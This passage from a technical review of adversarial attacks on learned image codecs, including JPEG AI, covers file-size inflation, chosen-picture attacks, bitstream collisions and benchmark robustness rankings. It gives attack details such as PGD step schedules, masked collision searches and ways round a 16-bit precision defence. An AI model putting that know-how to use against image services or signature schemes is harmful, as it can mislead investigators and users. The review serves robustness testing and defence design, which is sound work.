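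|---|---|---|
| BOP | 0.015 bpp | 0.46 bpp |
| HOP | 0.006 bpp | 0.55 bpp |

The largest of these increases would add 27 kilobytes to a Kodak-sized photograph. Files from most of the other codecs also barely grew at the lowest bitrates, and a few shrank slightly. Files from the largest version of QRes-VAE grew the most, by 16 bpp. The benchmark has no results for QRes-VAE under a direct attack on file size, so its worst case is unknown.

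Attacks on file size can also reduce image quality. On six of the 12 codecs with results for both objectives, the file-size attack caused a greater loss of fidelity than the reconstruction attack, as measured by δVMAF. For the 2018 hyperprior codec, δVMAF was 6.1 for the file-size attack and 1.9 for the reconstruction attack, although the reconstruction attack did more damage by SSIM. An attacker who wants a large file and a normal-looking picture should therefore include image quality in the objective.

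The most severe recent results come from Liang and colleagues, who also used their PGD attack to increase file size. With the same five codecs and a budget of 16/255, the average bitrate reached an estimated 17.97 bpp, three quarters of the uncompressed size. DCAE reached 14.29 bpp. They also ran a Carlini–Wagner attack on size and quality together. At its strongest setting, the average bitrate was 15.19 bpp and the average PSNR only 7.59 dB, so a single perturbation could cause both kinds of failure. Their defence, which adjusts each input before encoding, lowered the bitrate under the size-only attack to just under 12 bpp.

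In a separate test, the same researchers made codecs decode one photograph as another. HiFi-VRIC used 11.1 bpp for these pictures, even though the researchers did not design the attack to affect bitrate.

### When encoding takes too long

Liang and colleagues reported estimated bitrates because computing the exact ones would have taken unreasonably long. Such slow encoding is a second problem for anyone running a service, because a picture may occupy the encoder for a long time before there is any file to measure.

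It isn't clear which step was slow, but several could be. Estimating the size is quick because the encoder already has every latent value and can compute all the probabilities together. Coding handles the values in sequence, and in codecs such as MBT-2018 the software may also run the context model separately for each position. Liu and colleagues note that such codecs can take several minutes for one picture even without an attack. Escape codes add more work. JPEG AI's encoder leaves out values with a low predicted spread. If a perturbation raised the spread enough to prevent this, the coder could have up to five times as many values to process.

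An attack can also make a codec compute extremely large values. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Song2021 often produced numbers too large for their data type, and the researchers had to replace invalid pixel values with 255 before they could measure the damage. For HiFi-VRIC, the average gap between the latent values and their predicted means appears to have reached 49 million. An Elias gamma code for a number that large takes 51 bits. Lu and colleagues argue that adversarial tests are worth running even where nobody expects an attacker, because they expose this kind of numerical instability.

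A production encoder may be much faster than research software and may reject impossible values early. A test should still record encoding time, decoding time and memory use alongside bpp. It should also count crashes and timeouts as failures, because leaving those pictures out of the average would hide the attack's greatest successes.

### Size limits and fallback codecs

The consequences depend on how much spare capacity a system has. Consider a connection of 1 megabit per second that carries Kodak-sized pictures from MBT-2018 at its lowest quality. It can send about 23 clean pictures a second, but an attacked one at 6.23 bpp takes about 2.4 seconds. A live camera feed would stall. On a photo-sharing service, the effect is more gradual. If a share s of the uploads comes from attackers and each of their files is k times the normal size, total storage grows by a factor of

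1 + s(k − 1).

If 5% of uploads are 56 times the normal size, the service needs 3.75 times as much storage. If it limits every file to four times the normal size, it needs at most 1.15 times as much, even if the attackers know the limit and stay just below it.

The uncompressed size, 24 bpp, is too loose a limit, because even the attacked files in the tests by Liang and colleagues averaged less than that. A better limit would be based on the range of file sizes for clean pictures at the same quality setting. It would still have to allow for foliage, gravel and grainy night photographs, which legitimately need more bits than a clear sky.

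The encoder can first add up the estimated bits and reject pictures that are clearly over the limit before the slow coding begins. Because the estimate can be wrong in the tails, the encoder should also count the real bits as it writes them and stop when they pass the limit. A separate time limit covers pictures that stall the coder without producing much output.

The service can then easily refuse the picture, but a malicious app could perturb someone else's photographs so that the service refuses them too. Encoding the picture again at another quality level may help if the attacker targeted only one level. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that this would work less well on HiFi-VRIC than on most separately trained codecs.

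A conventional codec is a more dependable fallback. Liu and colleagues also tried their DCT-Net perturbations on JPEG, and the largest increase in file size was 53%. DCT-Net closely imitates JPEG, so this was a more demanding test for JPEG than for the learned codecs, though still not a full white-box attack. JPEG needs more bits than a learned codec for the same quality, but this would affect only the rejected pictures. The receiving software must support both formats, and the fallback needs its own size limit because pure noise takes many bits to encode in any codec.

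A size limit doesn't protect the picture, especially if the encoder meets it by lowering the quality. A combined attack could also damage the picture while keeping the file just under the limit. To detect the damage, the service would have to decode the file and compare the result with the upload before deleting the original.

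## Attacks that produce a chosen picture or a shared bitstream

Chosen-picture attacks and bitstream collisions are harder to notice than attacks that visibly damage the picture. A receiver who sees a badly damaged picture knows something went wrong and can ask for another copy. In these attacks, the receiver instead gets a different photograph from the one the sender compressed, and it looks ordinary.

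*Adversarial examples for generative models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes an early example of such an attack. A sender and a receiver share a compression network, and the attacker has a copy of it but can't alter the data sent between them. The attacker puts a picture of a kitten on a web page. The sender compresses the picture and sends it, and the receiver's decoder outputs a request to send money to the attacker. The sender and receiver can also be the same person at different times, as in an archive.

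### From digits to licence plates

Kos and colleagues attacked variational autoencoders, networks with an encoder and decoder much like a codec's, on small pictures such as digits and faces. One attack changed the input until its reconstruction matched that of a target picture. Another changed the input until its latents matched the target's. Later chosen-picture attacks on codecs mostly follow the first approach, and collision attacks follow the second.

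Chen and Ma adapted their FTDA attack to the 2018 hyperprior codec. Whenever the perturbation is within its limit, each step moves the reconstruction towards the target's reconstruction rather than away from the original's. On 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digits, the decoded digit was closer to the target than to the input.

They expected whole photographs to be much harder, so they targeted only a small region. In street scenes, they marked a car's licence plate and made the codec decode different numbers on it. Changing the pixels around the plate also helps, because each latent value depends on a wide patch of the picture. Their objective therefore allows some change to the background, with a penalty set by a weight.

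The only evidence for these edits is example pictures, without a success rate. A local edit may still be more useful to an attacker than a whole false scene, because one wrong plate number can mislead an investigation while the rest of the picture remains genuine.

### Why PGD stalls on whole photographs

Liang and colleagues, who attacked whole photographs in 2026, say the difficulty comes partly from image size but more from the wide identity region, where a codec nearly copies its input. A Kodak photograph has about 500 times as many pixel values as a small colour picture of a digit.

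If t is the target picture, the attack tries to lower ‖C(x + δ) − t‖². The direction in which it should change the pixels is

Jᵀ · (t − C(x + δ)) ≈ t − x.

The approximation holds in the identity region, where J is close to the identity matrix and C(x + δ) is close to x. Suppose a pixel has a value of 60 in the source and 200 in the target, and the budget is 20 levels. PGD raises the pixel to 80, the most the budget allows, and the codec decodes it as roughly 80. When this happens across the picture, the result is the faint ghost of the target that Liang and colleagues call a lazy example.

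To succeed, the attack has to reach the narrow amplification region, where a change of 20 levels can become one of 100 or more. This requires large steps at first and small ones later. In the LALIC example, steps of 0.01 (2.6 levels) eventually moved the perturbation away from the ghost, and its cosine similarity to the ghost was down to 0.21 at step 500. But such large steps kept overshooting, so the decoded picture never settled on the target. With steps half as large, the similarity was still 0.74 at step 500.

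The PGD²-GSM attack starts with large steps and halves them after each fifth of the run. Halving raised the PSNR between the decoded picture and the target by 2.9 to 4.1 dB over a constant step size, depending on the codec.

In later work on defences, Liang and colleagues suggest that the harmful inputs form a thin, strongly curved tube. Following the tube takes many small steps, but one large step is usually enough to leave it. This is a hypothesis based on how attacks behave, not on measurements of the tube's shape. The border between the two regions also depends partly on how much reconstruction error still counts as copying.

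### Results on full-size photographs

Liang and colleagues used two of the 24 Kodak photographs as targets, one for each orientation, and the other 22 as sources. They tried budgets of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, or about 15, 20 and 26 brightness levels, and between 500 and 40,000 steps. These are the average results with the largest budget and the longest runs:

| Codec | Steps | PSNR of decoded picture to target | Typical error, in levels |
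|---|---|---|---|
| LALIC | 1,500 | 23.2 dB | 18 |
| HiFi-VRIC | 5,000 | 21.9 dB | 20 |
| DCAE | 40,000 | 20.1 dB | 25 |
| CCA | 40,000 | 18.3 dB | 31 |

When a defence blocked the attack completely, the decoded pictures scored about 12 dB against the target, roughly the same as two unrelated photographs. Good compression usually scores above 30 dB. At 18 to 23 dB, a viewer would probably recognise the target's layout and main objects but also see heavy noise, blur or wrong colours.

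PSNR can't distinguish between these faults, and a very blurred copy of the target could also reach 20 dB. MS-SSIM gives some idea of the structure. In one set of runs, it was 0.79 for LALIC and 0.55 for CCA, compared with about 0.3 for the blocked attacks, so LALIC's output resembled the target much more closely than CCA's. Neither score shows that the attack could produce readable small print, such as the payment details in the kitten example.

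The table is also a poor way to rank the codecs, because their bitrates and numbers of steps differed, and either difference could affect the results. Clean pictures took about 0.11 bpp with LALIC and DCAE, 0.72 with CCA and 1.03 with HiFi-VRIC.

The attacked files were much larger than normal. With a budget of 0.08, DCAE's average rose from 0.106 to 0.986 bpp, or from about 5 to 48 kilobytes per photograph. CCA's average rose from 0.72 to 4.61 bpp, and LALIC's rose from 0.11 to 2.62 bpp. HiFi-VRIC failed to finish encoding within 300 seconds. A limit of four times the normal file size would reject the average attacked picture on the three codecs that finished.

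A large file doesn't prove that someone chose the decoded picture, because plain PGD also inflated the files when it failed to reproduce the target. An attacker could add a penalty for file size to the objective, though this might make the target harder to reach. Liang and colleagues didn't test such a penalty.

### Obstacles for a real attacker

The perturbations are large. With a budget of 0.10, the attacked input's PSNR against its source may be as low as 20 dB, so the input could be no closer to its source than the decoded picture is to the target. Reducing the budget doesn't necessarily hide the attack, because a faint image of the target is easier to see in the input when the budget is smaller and there are fewer steps. Liang and colleagues compared the decoded pictures with the targets but didn't compare the attacked inputs with their sources, so their figures don't show whether a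 moderator would notice the changes.

They also report that the attack is sensitive to its random starting point and that a single picture can take nearly as much computation as training a small model. At ten steps per second, for example, 40,000 steps would take a little over an hour. That is slow for a benchmark with thousands of pictures, but it may not deter an attacker who needs only one and can keep trying new starting points.

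The attack depends on very fine detail, which ordinary image processing can destroy. Liang and colleagues tested this by passing the attacked pictures through JPEG at quality 90 before the learned codec. They then repeated the attack with a differentiable imitation of JPEG included in the gradient calculation. The values are PSNR to the target, with a budget of 0.10:

| Codec | No JPEG step | JPEG step, attack unaware of it | JPEG step, attack adapted to it |
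|---|---|---|---|
| LALIC | 23.2 dB | 12.2 dB | 19.9 dB |
| HiFi-VRIC | 21.9 dB | 11.9 dB | 17.0 dB |
| DCAE | 20.1 dB | 12.2 dB | 15.0 dB |
| CCA | 18.1 dB | 12.4 dB | 14.0 dB |

A photo service that saves every upload as a JPEG before further processing would therefore stop the basic attack. An attacker who knows about this step can restore much of the attack's effect on LALIC but little on DCAE or CCA. In the group's later tests, added noise or a single step of test-time refinement also weakened the attack, though the attacker didn't know about either defence.

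Even saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file might weaken the attack. The published algorithm doesn't round the final picture to whole levels, and each step in the last fifth of a run changes a pixel by at most 0.16 levels.

All these perturbations came from white-box attacks on the same codec that later decoded them. Liang and colleagues don't report whether the perturbations transfer to another codec, so there is no published evidence that the method would work against a secret encoder.

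A successful attack may be difficult to prove afterwards. *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* (2025) reports that forensic tools for the older JPEG format don't carry over to JPEG AI, and that JPEG AI's artefacts are easy to confuse with those of AI-generated images. An investigator could mistake an authentic image for a fake, or dismiss signs of manipulation as compression artefacts.

### Why different pictures can share a file

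Every lossy codec has collisions, where different pictures compress to the same file. An uncompressed 256 × 256 colour picture takes about 1.57 million bits, so there are far more possible pictures than files of, say, 10,000 bits. The risk depends on whether the pictures that share a file look alike.

In the older JPEG format, two pictures that compress to the same file look alike. They produce the same file only if each pair of corresponding coefficients falls in the same rounding interval. In the standard's example table for brightness, the interval for the lowest frequency is 16 units wide, which corresponds to two levels of average brightness in an 8 × 8 block. Two grey pictures with the same file therefore have nearly the same average brightness in every block and look the same from a distance.

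A learned encoder has no such guarantee. It usually produces fewer latent values than the picture has pixel values (one for every three in JPEG AI), which lets many pixel changes cancel out in the latent. Its nonlinear layers can also map very different pictures to nearly the same latent. Rounding then removes the small differences that remain (2.1 and 2.4 both become 2), so the attacker doesn't have to match the latent exactly.

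Madden, Dorje and Li (2025), in *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations*, express this risk with a contraction constant, the largest possible value of

‖x − y‖ / ‖f(x) − f(y)‖

for any two pictures x and y. A large value means that some distant pictures have similar latents. They show that colliding pictures are at most √2 apart per pixel with a conventional transform, and at most √2 times this constant with a learned one.

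However, the proof treats pixels as independent random values with a variance of 1. Two unrelated pictures are also √2 apart on average under that assumption, so the bound doesn't show that conventional codecs are safe, and the experiments are better evidence.

### Forcing a collision

The attack starts from a source picture and lowers

‖f(x) − f(t)‖,

the distance between its latent and the target's. It ignores rounding and entropy coding during the search, compares the actual files after every step and stops when they are identical.

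Plain gradient descent tends to turn the source into a copy of the target, which makes the collision useless. Madden and colleagues prevent this with a mask that lets the attack change only every third row of pixels, though by any amount. The other rows stay unchanged, so the source scene remains recognisable.

The researchers tested three older codecs on faces from CelebA, general photographs from ImageNet and the Kodak set, all resized to 256 × 256 pixels. Two of the codecs were factorised models, which have no hyperprior, and the third was the 2018 hyperprior codec. These are the shares of attempts that produced identical files:

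| Quality level | Factorised codecs: CelebA / ImageNet / Kodak | Hyperprior codec: CelebA / ImageNet / Kodak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 100% / 100% / 100% | 19% / 5% / 33% |
| 2 | 100% / 100% / 100% | 11% / 4% / 17% |
| 3 | 100% / 100% / 100% | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 4 | 32% / 94% / 92% | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 5 and above | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

The hyperprior codec was harder to attack than the others, even with 20,000 steps instead of 5,000. One likely reason is that the second latent must also match. Higher quality levels preserve more differences between pictures, so fewer collisions are possible.

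The masked attack produced no collisions in the older JPEG format, and PGD and Carlini–Wagner produced none in any codec. When Madden and colleagues raised PGD's budget until it succeeded 5% of the time, the MS-SSIM between the attacked picture and its source fell to 0.02.

The masked attack's changes are easy to see. Across successful and failed attempts, the attacked pictures had an average MS-SSIM of 0.71 to 0.75 with their sources and 0.11 to 0.18 with their targets. A viewer would probably recognise the source but see obvious noise.

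A collision is also an unusually complete chosen-picture attack. Because the two files are identical, the attacked picture decodes to exactly the target's reconstruction, with no trace of the source. The file has the target's normal size, so the size limit that could catch the attacks by Liang and colleagues wouldn't catch a collision.

Collisions matter most where a digital signature or a blockchain record covers only the compressed file. Someone could approve one of two colliding pictures and later claim that the file came from the other. Also signing a hash of the original pixels would show which picture the signer had, and viewing the decoded picture before signing would reveal a substitution.

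At least 90% of the collisions found on one factorised codec also worked on the other, but none transferred between those codecs and the hyperprior codec. That rate is surprisingly high for exact collisions tested on a different network. The two factorised codecs also have identical success rates throughout the table, so anyone replicating the work should check that their trained weights are independent.

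### Does lower precision prevent collisions?

Madden and colleagues noticed that their attack stopped working when the graphics card used a faster, less precise number format. As a defence, they converted some latent values or model weights from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. At the lowest quality level, this cut the attack's success rate to zero on all three codecs for both CelebA and ImageNet. The drop is impressive for the factorised codecs, where the attack had always succeeded, but less so for the hyperprior codec on ImageNet, where it had succeeded only 5% of the time.

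The defence makes collisions harder to find but can't eliminate them, because there are far more pictures than files. Its success may also depend on a weakness in the attack, which can bring a latent value very close to the target's without making both round to the same integer. For example, a target value of 2.4999 rounds to 2, but an attacked value of 2.5001 rounds to 3, and one such error prevents the collision. Among tens of thousands of latent values, some are bound to lie this close to a rounding threshold.

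An attacker could aim for the rounded value, 2, instead of 2.4999. That would leave a margin of half a step on either side, usually much more than the error from 16-bit arithmetic. The attacker could also use the 16-bit encoder to check for collisions while computing gradients at full precision. Madden and colleagues don't report testing either approach, so their result doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attack designed for it.

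Lower precision can also cause compatibility problems. Lu and colleagues explain that the encoder and decoder must compute the same probabilities, and that tiny numerical differences between machines can make the file undecodable. If the 16-bit values affect those probabilities, both sides need exactly the same arithmetic. Rounding differences could also cause problems for applications that sign compressed files, because two machines could produce different files from the same photograph.

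### What is known about JPEG AI

None of these studies tested a chosen-picture attack or a collision on JPEG AI. The JPEG results from Madden and colleagues are for the 1992 format, and Liang and colleagues used other learned codecs in both of their 2026 papers. The two robustness studies that do include JPEG AI, by Kovalev and colleagues and by Bychkov and colleagues, optimized attacks to damage the image or enlarge the file, not to produce a particular picture or identical files.

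JPEG AI may give different results because it has three synthesis transforms, and a chosen-picture attack computed for one might fail with another. A test should therefore decode every attacked file with all three.

A collision does not depend on which transform the receiver uses, because the files themselves are identical. But the attacker would have to match the hyperprior as well as the rounded remainders. The 2018 hyperprior codec was difficult to attack, which suggests that this would be harder than attacking a factorised codec. A first test could use small pictures at JPEG AI's lowest bitrate, where collisions were easiest to find on the older codecs.

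## How JPEG AI compares with other codecs under attack

Two published studies have tested JPEG AI and other learned codecs against the same attacks. In November 2024, Kovalev and colleagues found JPEG AI relatively robust. In March 2026, a larger benchmark by Bychkov and colleagues ranked a newer version of JPEG AI in the middle of the codecs tested. The two teams share members, so neither study is an independent check on the other.

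### The 2024 comparison

Kovalev and colleagues tested six attacks on JPEG AI versions 4.1, 5.1 and 6.1 and on nine other families of learned codec. JPEG AI was fairly robust. Newer versions did better than older ones, and BOP did better than HOP, which has the heavier decoder.

The researchers computed the attacks on the core networks alone, then also scored them on the full codec with its default tools. The full-codec scores therefore don't cover an attacker who targets the tools as well.

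The improvement from version to version is encouraging, but the developers changed many things between releases, so the trend doesn't show which change helped or whether the next release will improve further.

### The 2026 benchmark

The benchmark covers 13 codecs from nine families, at three or four bitrates each, for a total of 47 versions. It also lists a tenth family, EVC, but the result tables omit it. The benchmark includes version 7.1 of JPEG AI, as BOP and HOP.

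Most of the testing used three sets of images: the 24 Kodak photographs, 50 Cityscapes street scenes of 512 × 256 pixels, and a collection of 1,000 images of 299 × 299 pixels made for testing attacks on classifiers. Bychkov and colleagues found almost the same pattern on all three sets, and on other images from ImageNet and CLIC.

Six of the eight attacks are white-box. Applying these six with six objectives to nine codec families produces 324 attacked pictures from one photograph, or more than 1,400 when every bitrate is included. JPEG AI was among the slowest codecs to test, and its memory use peaked at 3 to 4 gigabytes, while the older hyperprior codecs stayed well below 1. This computational load helps explain why the researchers shared attack settings across codecs.

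These results are for the reconstruction objective, which pushes C(x') away from x'. They are averaged over all attacks and bitrates, and lower is better in every column. VMAF runs from 0 to 100 and SSIM usually from 0 to 1.

| Codec | ΔVMAF | δVMAF | δSSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBT-2018 | 2.76 | 1.61 | 0.146 |
| 2018 hyperprior codec | 3.61 | 1.88 | 0.147 |
| Cheng2020 (attention) | 4.03 | 2.43 | 0.153 |
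| Factorised codec | 4.28 | 3.18 | 0.156 |
| MBT-2018 without its context model | 6.43 | 1.65 | 0.151 |
| **JPEG AI 7.1, HOP** | 7.67 | 1.66 | 0.230 |
| LIC-TCM | 8.95 | 2.81 | 0.154 |
| **JPEG AI 7.1, BOP** | 9.70 | 3.32 | 0.200 |
| ELIC | 11.9 | 2.82 | 0.151 |
| Cheng2020 (anchor) | 13.1 | 11.7 | 0.167 |
| QRes-VAE | 15.2 | 9.82 | 0.207 |
| HiFiC | 15.6 | 6.12 | 0.260 |
| CDC | 40.1 | 23.9 | 0.275 |

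HOP ranks sixth and BOP eighth by ΔVMAF. For the same attacks, HOP ranks third by δVMAF and eleventh by δSSIM. Only MBT-2018, in first place, and CDC, in last, keep the same rank across all three metrics.

The objective also matters. These are JPEG AI's ranks among the 13 codecs for each one:

| Attack objective | HOP, by ΔVMAF | BOP, by ΔVMAF | HOP, by δVMAF | BOP, by δVMAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
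| Reconstruction | 6 | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Reconstruction, brightness only | 6 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| FTDA | 5 | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Added noise | 7 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Total damage, brightness only | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| File size (12 codecs) | 5 | 8 | 1 | 5 |

JPEG AI took the top two places under one objective, but that result alone doesn't show that it is more robust overall. The last row shows how much picture quality drops when an attacker tries to inflate the file, so it doesn't rank the codecs by file growth.

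### Why the verdict changed

Bychkov and colleagues published a first version of the benchmark in June 2025, and it already showed this order at the top and bottom. MBT-2018, the Ballé codecs and the attention version of Cheng2020 had the best ΔVMAF, while CDC, HiFiC and QRes-VAE were among the least stable.

JPEG AI 7.1 could be less robust than 6.1, but the 2026 tables contain only 7.1, so we can't use them to compare the two versions. The attacks, their settings and the averaging method also changed between the studies.

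Different scoring formulas may explain part of the difference. It is unclear whether the 2024 figures use the Δ or the δ formula, and the June 2025 paper gives both formulas as definitions of Δ. If the 2024 study used δ, its favourable verdict would be consistent with HOP's third place by δVMAF in 2026, and "relatively robust" and "mid-table" could describe a similar level of robustness.

### BOP and HOP

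The two studies also seem to disagree about which version of JPEG AI is stronger. BOP came out ahead in 2024, but HOP has the better average ΔVMAF in 2026. The results for each bitrate resolve most of this conflict:

| Bitrate | ΔVMAF, HOP / BOP | δSSIM, HOP / BOP | δPSNR, HOP / BOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 16.9 / 20.6 | 0.185 / 0.186 | 2.3 / 2.4 dB |
| Second | 8.6 / 13.8 | 0.209 / 0.207 | 3.8 / 3.9 dB |
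| Third | 3.8 / 3.7 | 0.223 / 0.203 | 6.2 / 5.6 dB |
| Highest | 1.4 / 0.8 | 0.302 / 0.203 | 10.3 / 7.7 dB |

HOP ranks above BOP overall only because of its results at the two lowest bitrates, where ΔVMAF is large for both. At the two highest bitrates, BOP is better on all three scores, and by a wide margin on SSIM.

HOP's weakness at the highest bitrate in this table barely shows in VMAF, but it does under a different attack objective. When Bychkov and colleagues aimed the attack at total damage to brightness, HOP's δVMAF at that bitrate rose from 1.2 to 6.2, while BOP's fell from 1.1 to 0.7. An attacker who knows which metric the tester uses could choose an objective to suit it.

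The choice of attack has an even larger effect. Against HOP at the highest bitrate, the capped version of MADC produced a ΔSSIM of 0.383, while FTDA produced −0.018, meaning the codec slightly suppressed the perturbation. A study that used only FTDA would have missed HOP's vulnerability. At the same bitrate, no attack except plain MADC, which is nearly invisible, raised BOP's ΔSSIM above −0.097.

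HOP already shows some weakness at the third bitrate, one step lower. Under the mixed version of MADC, its average ΔPSNR was only −0.5 dB, but the spread was 6.4 dB. BOP averaged −3.9 dB with a spread of 1.5 dB. HOP probably suppressed the perturbation on most pictures and failed badly on a few.

HOP's heavier synthesis transform is an obvious possible cause. But the two decoders also have separately trained weights, and the tests may have paired them with different encoders. Feeding the same attacked files to both decoders would help separate these causes.

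### Are generative codecs weaker?

Bychkov and colleagues conclude that generative codecs, which are trained to produce plausible pictures and may invent detail, are among the most vulnerable to attack. They put three families in this group: CDC, which uses a diffusion model; HiFiC, which was trained to produce pictures that a second network classifies as real; and QRes-VAE, which uses a variational autoencoder.

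The evidence is strongest for CDC and HiFiC. Every version of both has a δSSIM of at least 0.25, higher than for any version of the other codecs except HOP and QRes-VAE at their highest bitrates.

QRes-VAE fits the group less well. The 2018 hyperprior codec is also a form of variational autoencoder, and it is one of the most robust codecs in the benchmark. QRes-VAE's poor average also depends heavily on one version. To show that generative design matters apart from size, the researchers compare QRes-VAE with ELIC, a non-generative codec with a similar number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). But two of the three versions of each codec have nearly the same ΔVMAF:

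| Version | QRes-VAE | ELIC |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest bitrate | 17.4 | 17.2 |
| Middle bitrate | 3.5 | 14.7 |
| Highest bitrate | 24.7 | 3.9 |

Something specific to the largest QRes-VAE model seems to make it vulnerable. Generative design is probably not the main cause, because the middle-bitrate version shares that design and is about as robust as ELIC at its highest bitrate. Attacks on the largest QRes-VAE model also produced by far the largest files.

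The proposed explanation is that generative codecs rely on a latent description of the whole picture, so a small change can affect all of it, while other codecs work locally. This distinction doesn't separate the groups cleanly, because HiFiC, a generative codec, also stores a grid of latent values tied to positions in the picture, and non-generative codecs with attention layers can combine information from distant parts of the picture.

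Full-reference metrics may also exaggerate the weakness of generative codecs. A codec may generate one pattern of grass for the clean picture and another for the attacked one. Both may look natural, but the differences would register as damage in a pixel-by-pixel comparison. A diffusion decoder can also produce different pictures from the same file if it starts from new random noise each time. A tester should fix the random seed, or decode the clean file twice to measure how much the results differ without an attack.

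*Keep It Real*, a 2025 workshop paper, found that realism can even help against another kind of attack, in which the attacker tries to change a classifier's answer. The researchers used codecs to clean pictures before classification and attacked the codec and classifier together. Codecs with realistic reconstructions were substantially harder to attack than those without. A codec could reconstruct grass that differed from the original and still pass this test, as long as the classifier's answer stayed the same.

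### Does size make a codec weaker?

In the benchmark, larger models tended to be more vulnerable to the attacks. The Spearman correlation between a model's size and the average effect of the attacks was 0.724 (p < 10⁻⁸).

The tiny p-value assumes 47 independent observations, but four versions of one codec share a design, a training method and often a weakness. The same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.005 with 13 observations, one for each codec, and about 0.03 with nine, one for each family. That would still suggest a link, but with much less certainty.

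Codec versions for higher bitrates usually have more parameters, and newer codecs tend to be larger than older ones. Bychkov and colleagues suggest that extra parameters give attacks more paths to exploit, but acknowledge that bitrate and generative design could explain some of the pattern.

The attention version of Cheng2020 adds modules to the anchor version, yet it was more robust, with an average δVMAF of 2.4 compared with 11.7 for the anchor. Liu and colleagues had also found the attention version more robust at every quality level in their white-box attack on file size. Its files grew by a factor of 2.8 to 8.6, depending on the quality level, and the anchor version's by 6.0 to 30.1.

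The anchor version also becomes much more vulnerable partway up its quality range. In the file-size attack, files grew by a factor of 9.9 at level 3 and 30.1 at level 4. In the benchmark, ΔVMAF jumped from 3.6 at level 2 to 18.0 at level 4. Network size could be responsible, because the pretrained CompressAI networks that Liu and colleagues used widen from 128 to 192 channels at level 4. But the attention version widens at the same level without a comparable jump.

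To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train the same design at several widths, with the same data and target bitrate, and attack each version with the settings that work best against it. Until they do, size is a reasonable warning sign but a poor reason to reject a codec.

### Is stronger compression safer?

Bychkov and colleagues also conclude that, within a codec family, the versions that compress most are the most robust. They suggest that these versions blur fine detail and so erase the perturbation. Their tables support the conclusion for some scores and contradict it for others.

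This table compares each codec's lowest and highest bitrate under the reconstruction objective. It leaves out CDC because the labels don't make the order of its bitrates clear:

| Score | Codecs weaker at the highest bitrate | Codecs weaker at the lowest bitrate |
|---|---|---|
| δPSNR | 12 | 0 |
| ΔSSIM | 8 | 4 |
| δSSIM | 6 | 6 |
| ΔPSNR | 6 | 6 |
| δVMAF | 4 | 8 |
| ΔVMAF | 2 | 10 |

(Some of these differences are tiny, such as 0.154 against 0.155.)

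Measured by ΔVMAF, where higher scores mean less robustness, JPEG AI is much less robust at stronger compression. Its base operating point (BOP) scores 20.6 at the lowest bitrate and 0.8 at the highest. Between the same two points, ELIC falls from 17.2 to 3.9 and LIC-TCM from 13.9 to 4.4. Only QRes-VAE and the anchor version of Cheng2020 clearly become more robust with stronger compression.

The unanimous result for δPSNR comes partly from how the score is calculated. Suppose an attack adds a mean squared error of 100 to the reconstruction, whatever the bitrate. A low-bitrate codec that normally reaches 28 dB has an error of 103 before the attack, so the total rises to 203 and PSNR falls by 2.9 dB. A high-bitrate codec that normally reaches 37 dB has an error of only 13, so the total rises to 113 and PSNR falls by 9.4 dB. δPSNR therefore makes the high-bitrate codec look much more fragile,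 even though the attack adds the same error to both and the high-bitrate reconstruction is still closer to the original.

ΔVMAF may have the opposite tendency. At low bitrates, each stored value carries more of the picture's visible structure, so a faint perturbation that changes a few values can make the two reconstructions look quite different, even if neither is a very good copy.

HOP, Cheng2020 (anchor) and QRes-VAE break down suddenly at high bitrates, and their highest-bitrate versions are the weakest by both PSNR and SSIM. For most of the other codecs, the relationship between bitrate and robustness depends on what the user wants to protect. The benchmark's summary tables don't include the total damage, which is the difference between the original image x and the decoded attacked image C(x').

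### Are hand-designed codecs safer?

Liang and colleagues describe learned codecs as more susceptible to attack than JPEG, JPEG 2000 and the video standards HEVC and VVC. This is plausible because JPEG's fixed linear transform can't amplify a perturbation beyond what rounding allows. But neither comparative study ranks JPEG AI against a hand-designed codec, so we don't know how they compare under equally strong attacks.

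A fair comparison has to give the attacker gradients for JPEG as well as for the learned codecs. Hasan and Richter (2025), in *Robustness of Machine Learning Based Compression*, did this by replacing JPEG with a differentiable version during the attack. They trained a network to produce perturbations for this version and for two learned codecs, then measured the output error with an ordinary JPEG program. A trained attack network is fast, but optimising each picture separately is usually a more demanding test.

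For file size, Liu and colleagues provide a direct comparison with their black-box attack, which uses the JPEG-like DCT-Net surrogates. Its most effective perturbations increased the average file size by these amounts:

| Codec | Lowest quality tested | Highest quality tested |
|---|---|---|
| Factorised codec | 16% | 55% |
| JPEG | 27% | 53% |
| MBT-2018 | 38% | 95% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that JPEG is more robust than learned codecs of similar quality. That is true of most learned codecs they tested, but the factorised codec did about as well as JPEG or better, though the test was harder for JPEG. The result suggests that the entropy model matters at least as much as whether a codec is learned. An attacker could make a hyperprior predict badly, and neither JPEG nor the factorised codec has one.

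A typical VVC encoder tries several ways of coding each block, measures the actual error and size of each, and keeps the best compromise, a protection that JPEG and most learned codecs lack. A perturbation may change which option the encoder picks, but the encoder will reject one that reproduces the block badly if a better one is available without using many more bits. A standard learned encoder runs its network once and stores the result without checking the decoded picture. This suggests that VVC should resist attacks on picture quality well, but the reasoning applies less to file size, and a test would still have to confirm it.

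### Noise, blur and snow

Learned codecs can do well on pictures damaged by ordinary causes, but this doesn't mean they will do well under attack. Lieberman, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Image Compression*, applied 15 types of ordinary damage, each at five strengths, to the Kodak photographs and another common test set. They then compared JPEG, JPEG 2000 and VVC with several versions of the 2018 hyperprior codec and with ELIC.

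The researchers measured how faithfully a codec reproduces the damaged picture, by comparing C(x') with x', and separately how close its output comes to the undamaged original, by comparing C(x') with x.

All the codecs reproduced snowy and blurred pictures well. Blurred pictures were often easier to compress faithfully than clean ones because they contained less detail. Shot noise, the random speckle in photographs taken in poor light, was much harder to reproduce. At the mildest strength, PSNR against the noisy picture was only in the low 20s, and at the strongest no codec exceeded 14 dB. The strength of the noise affected PSNR far more than the choice of codec did.

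However, the learned codecs were better at removing the noise, and their output was closer to the clean original than JPEG's or JPEG 2000's at every noise strength shown. No codec helped much against snow or blur.

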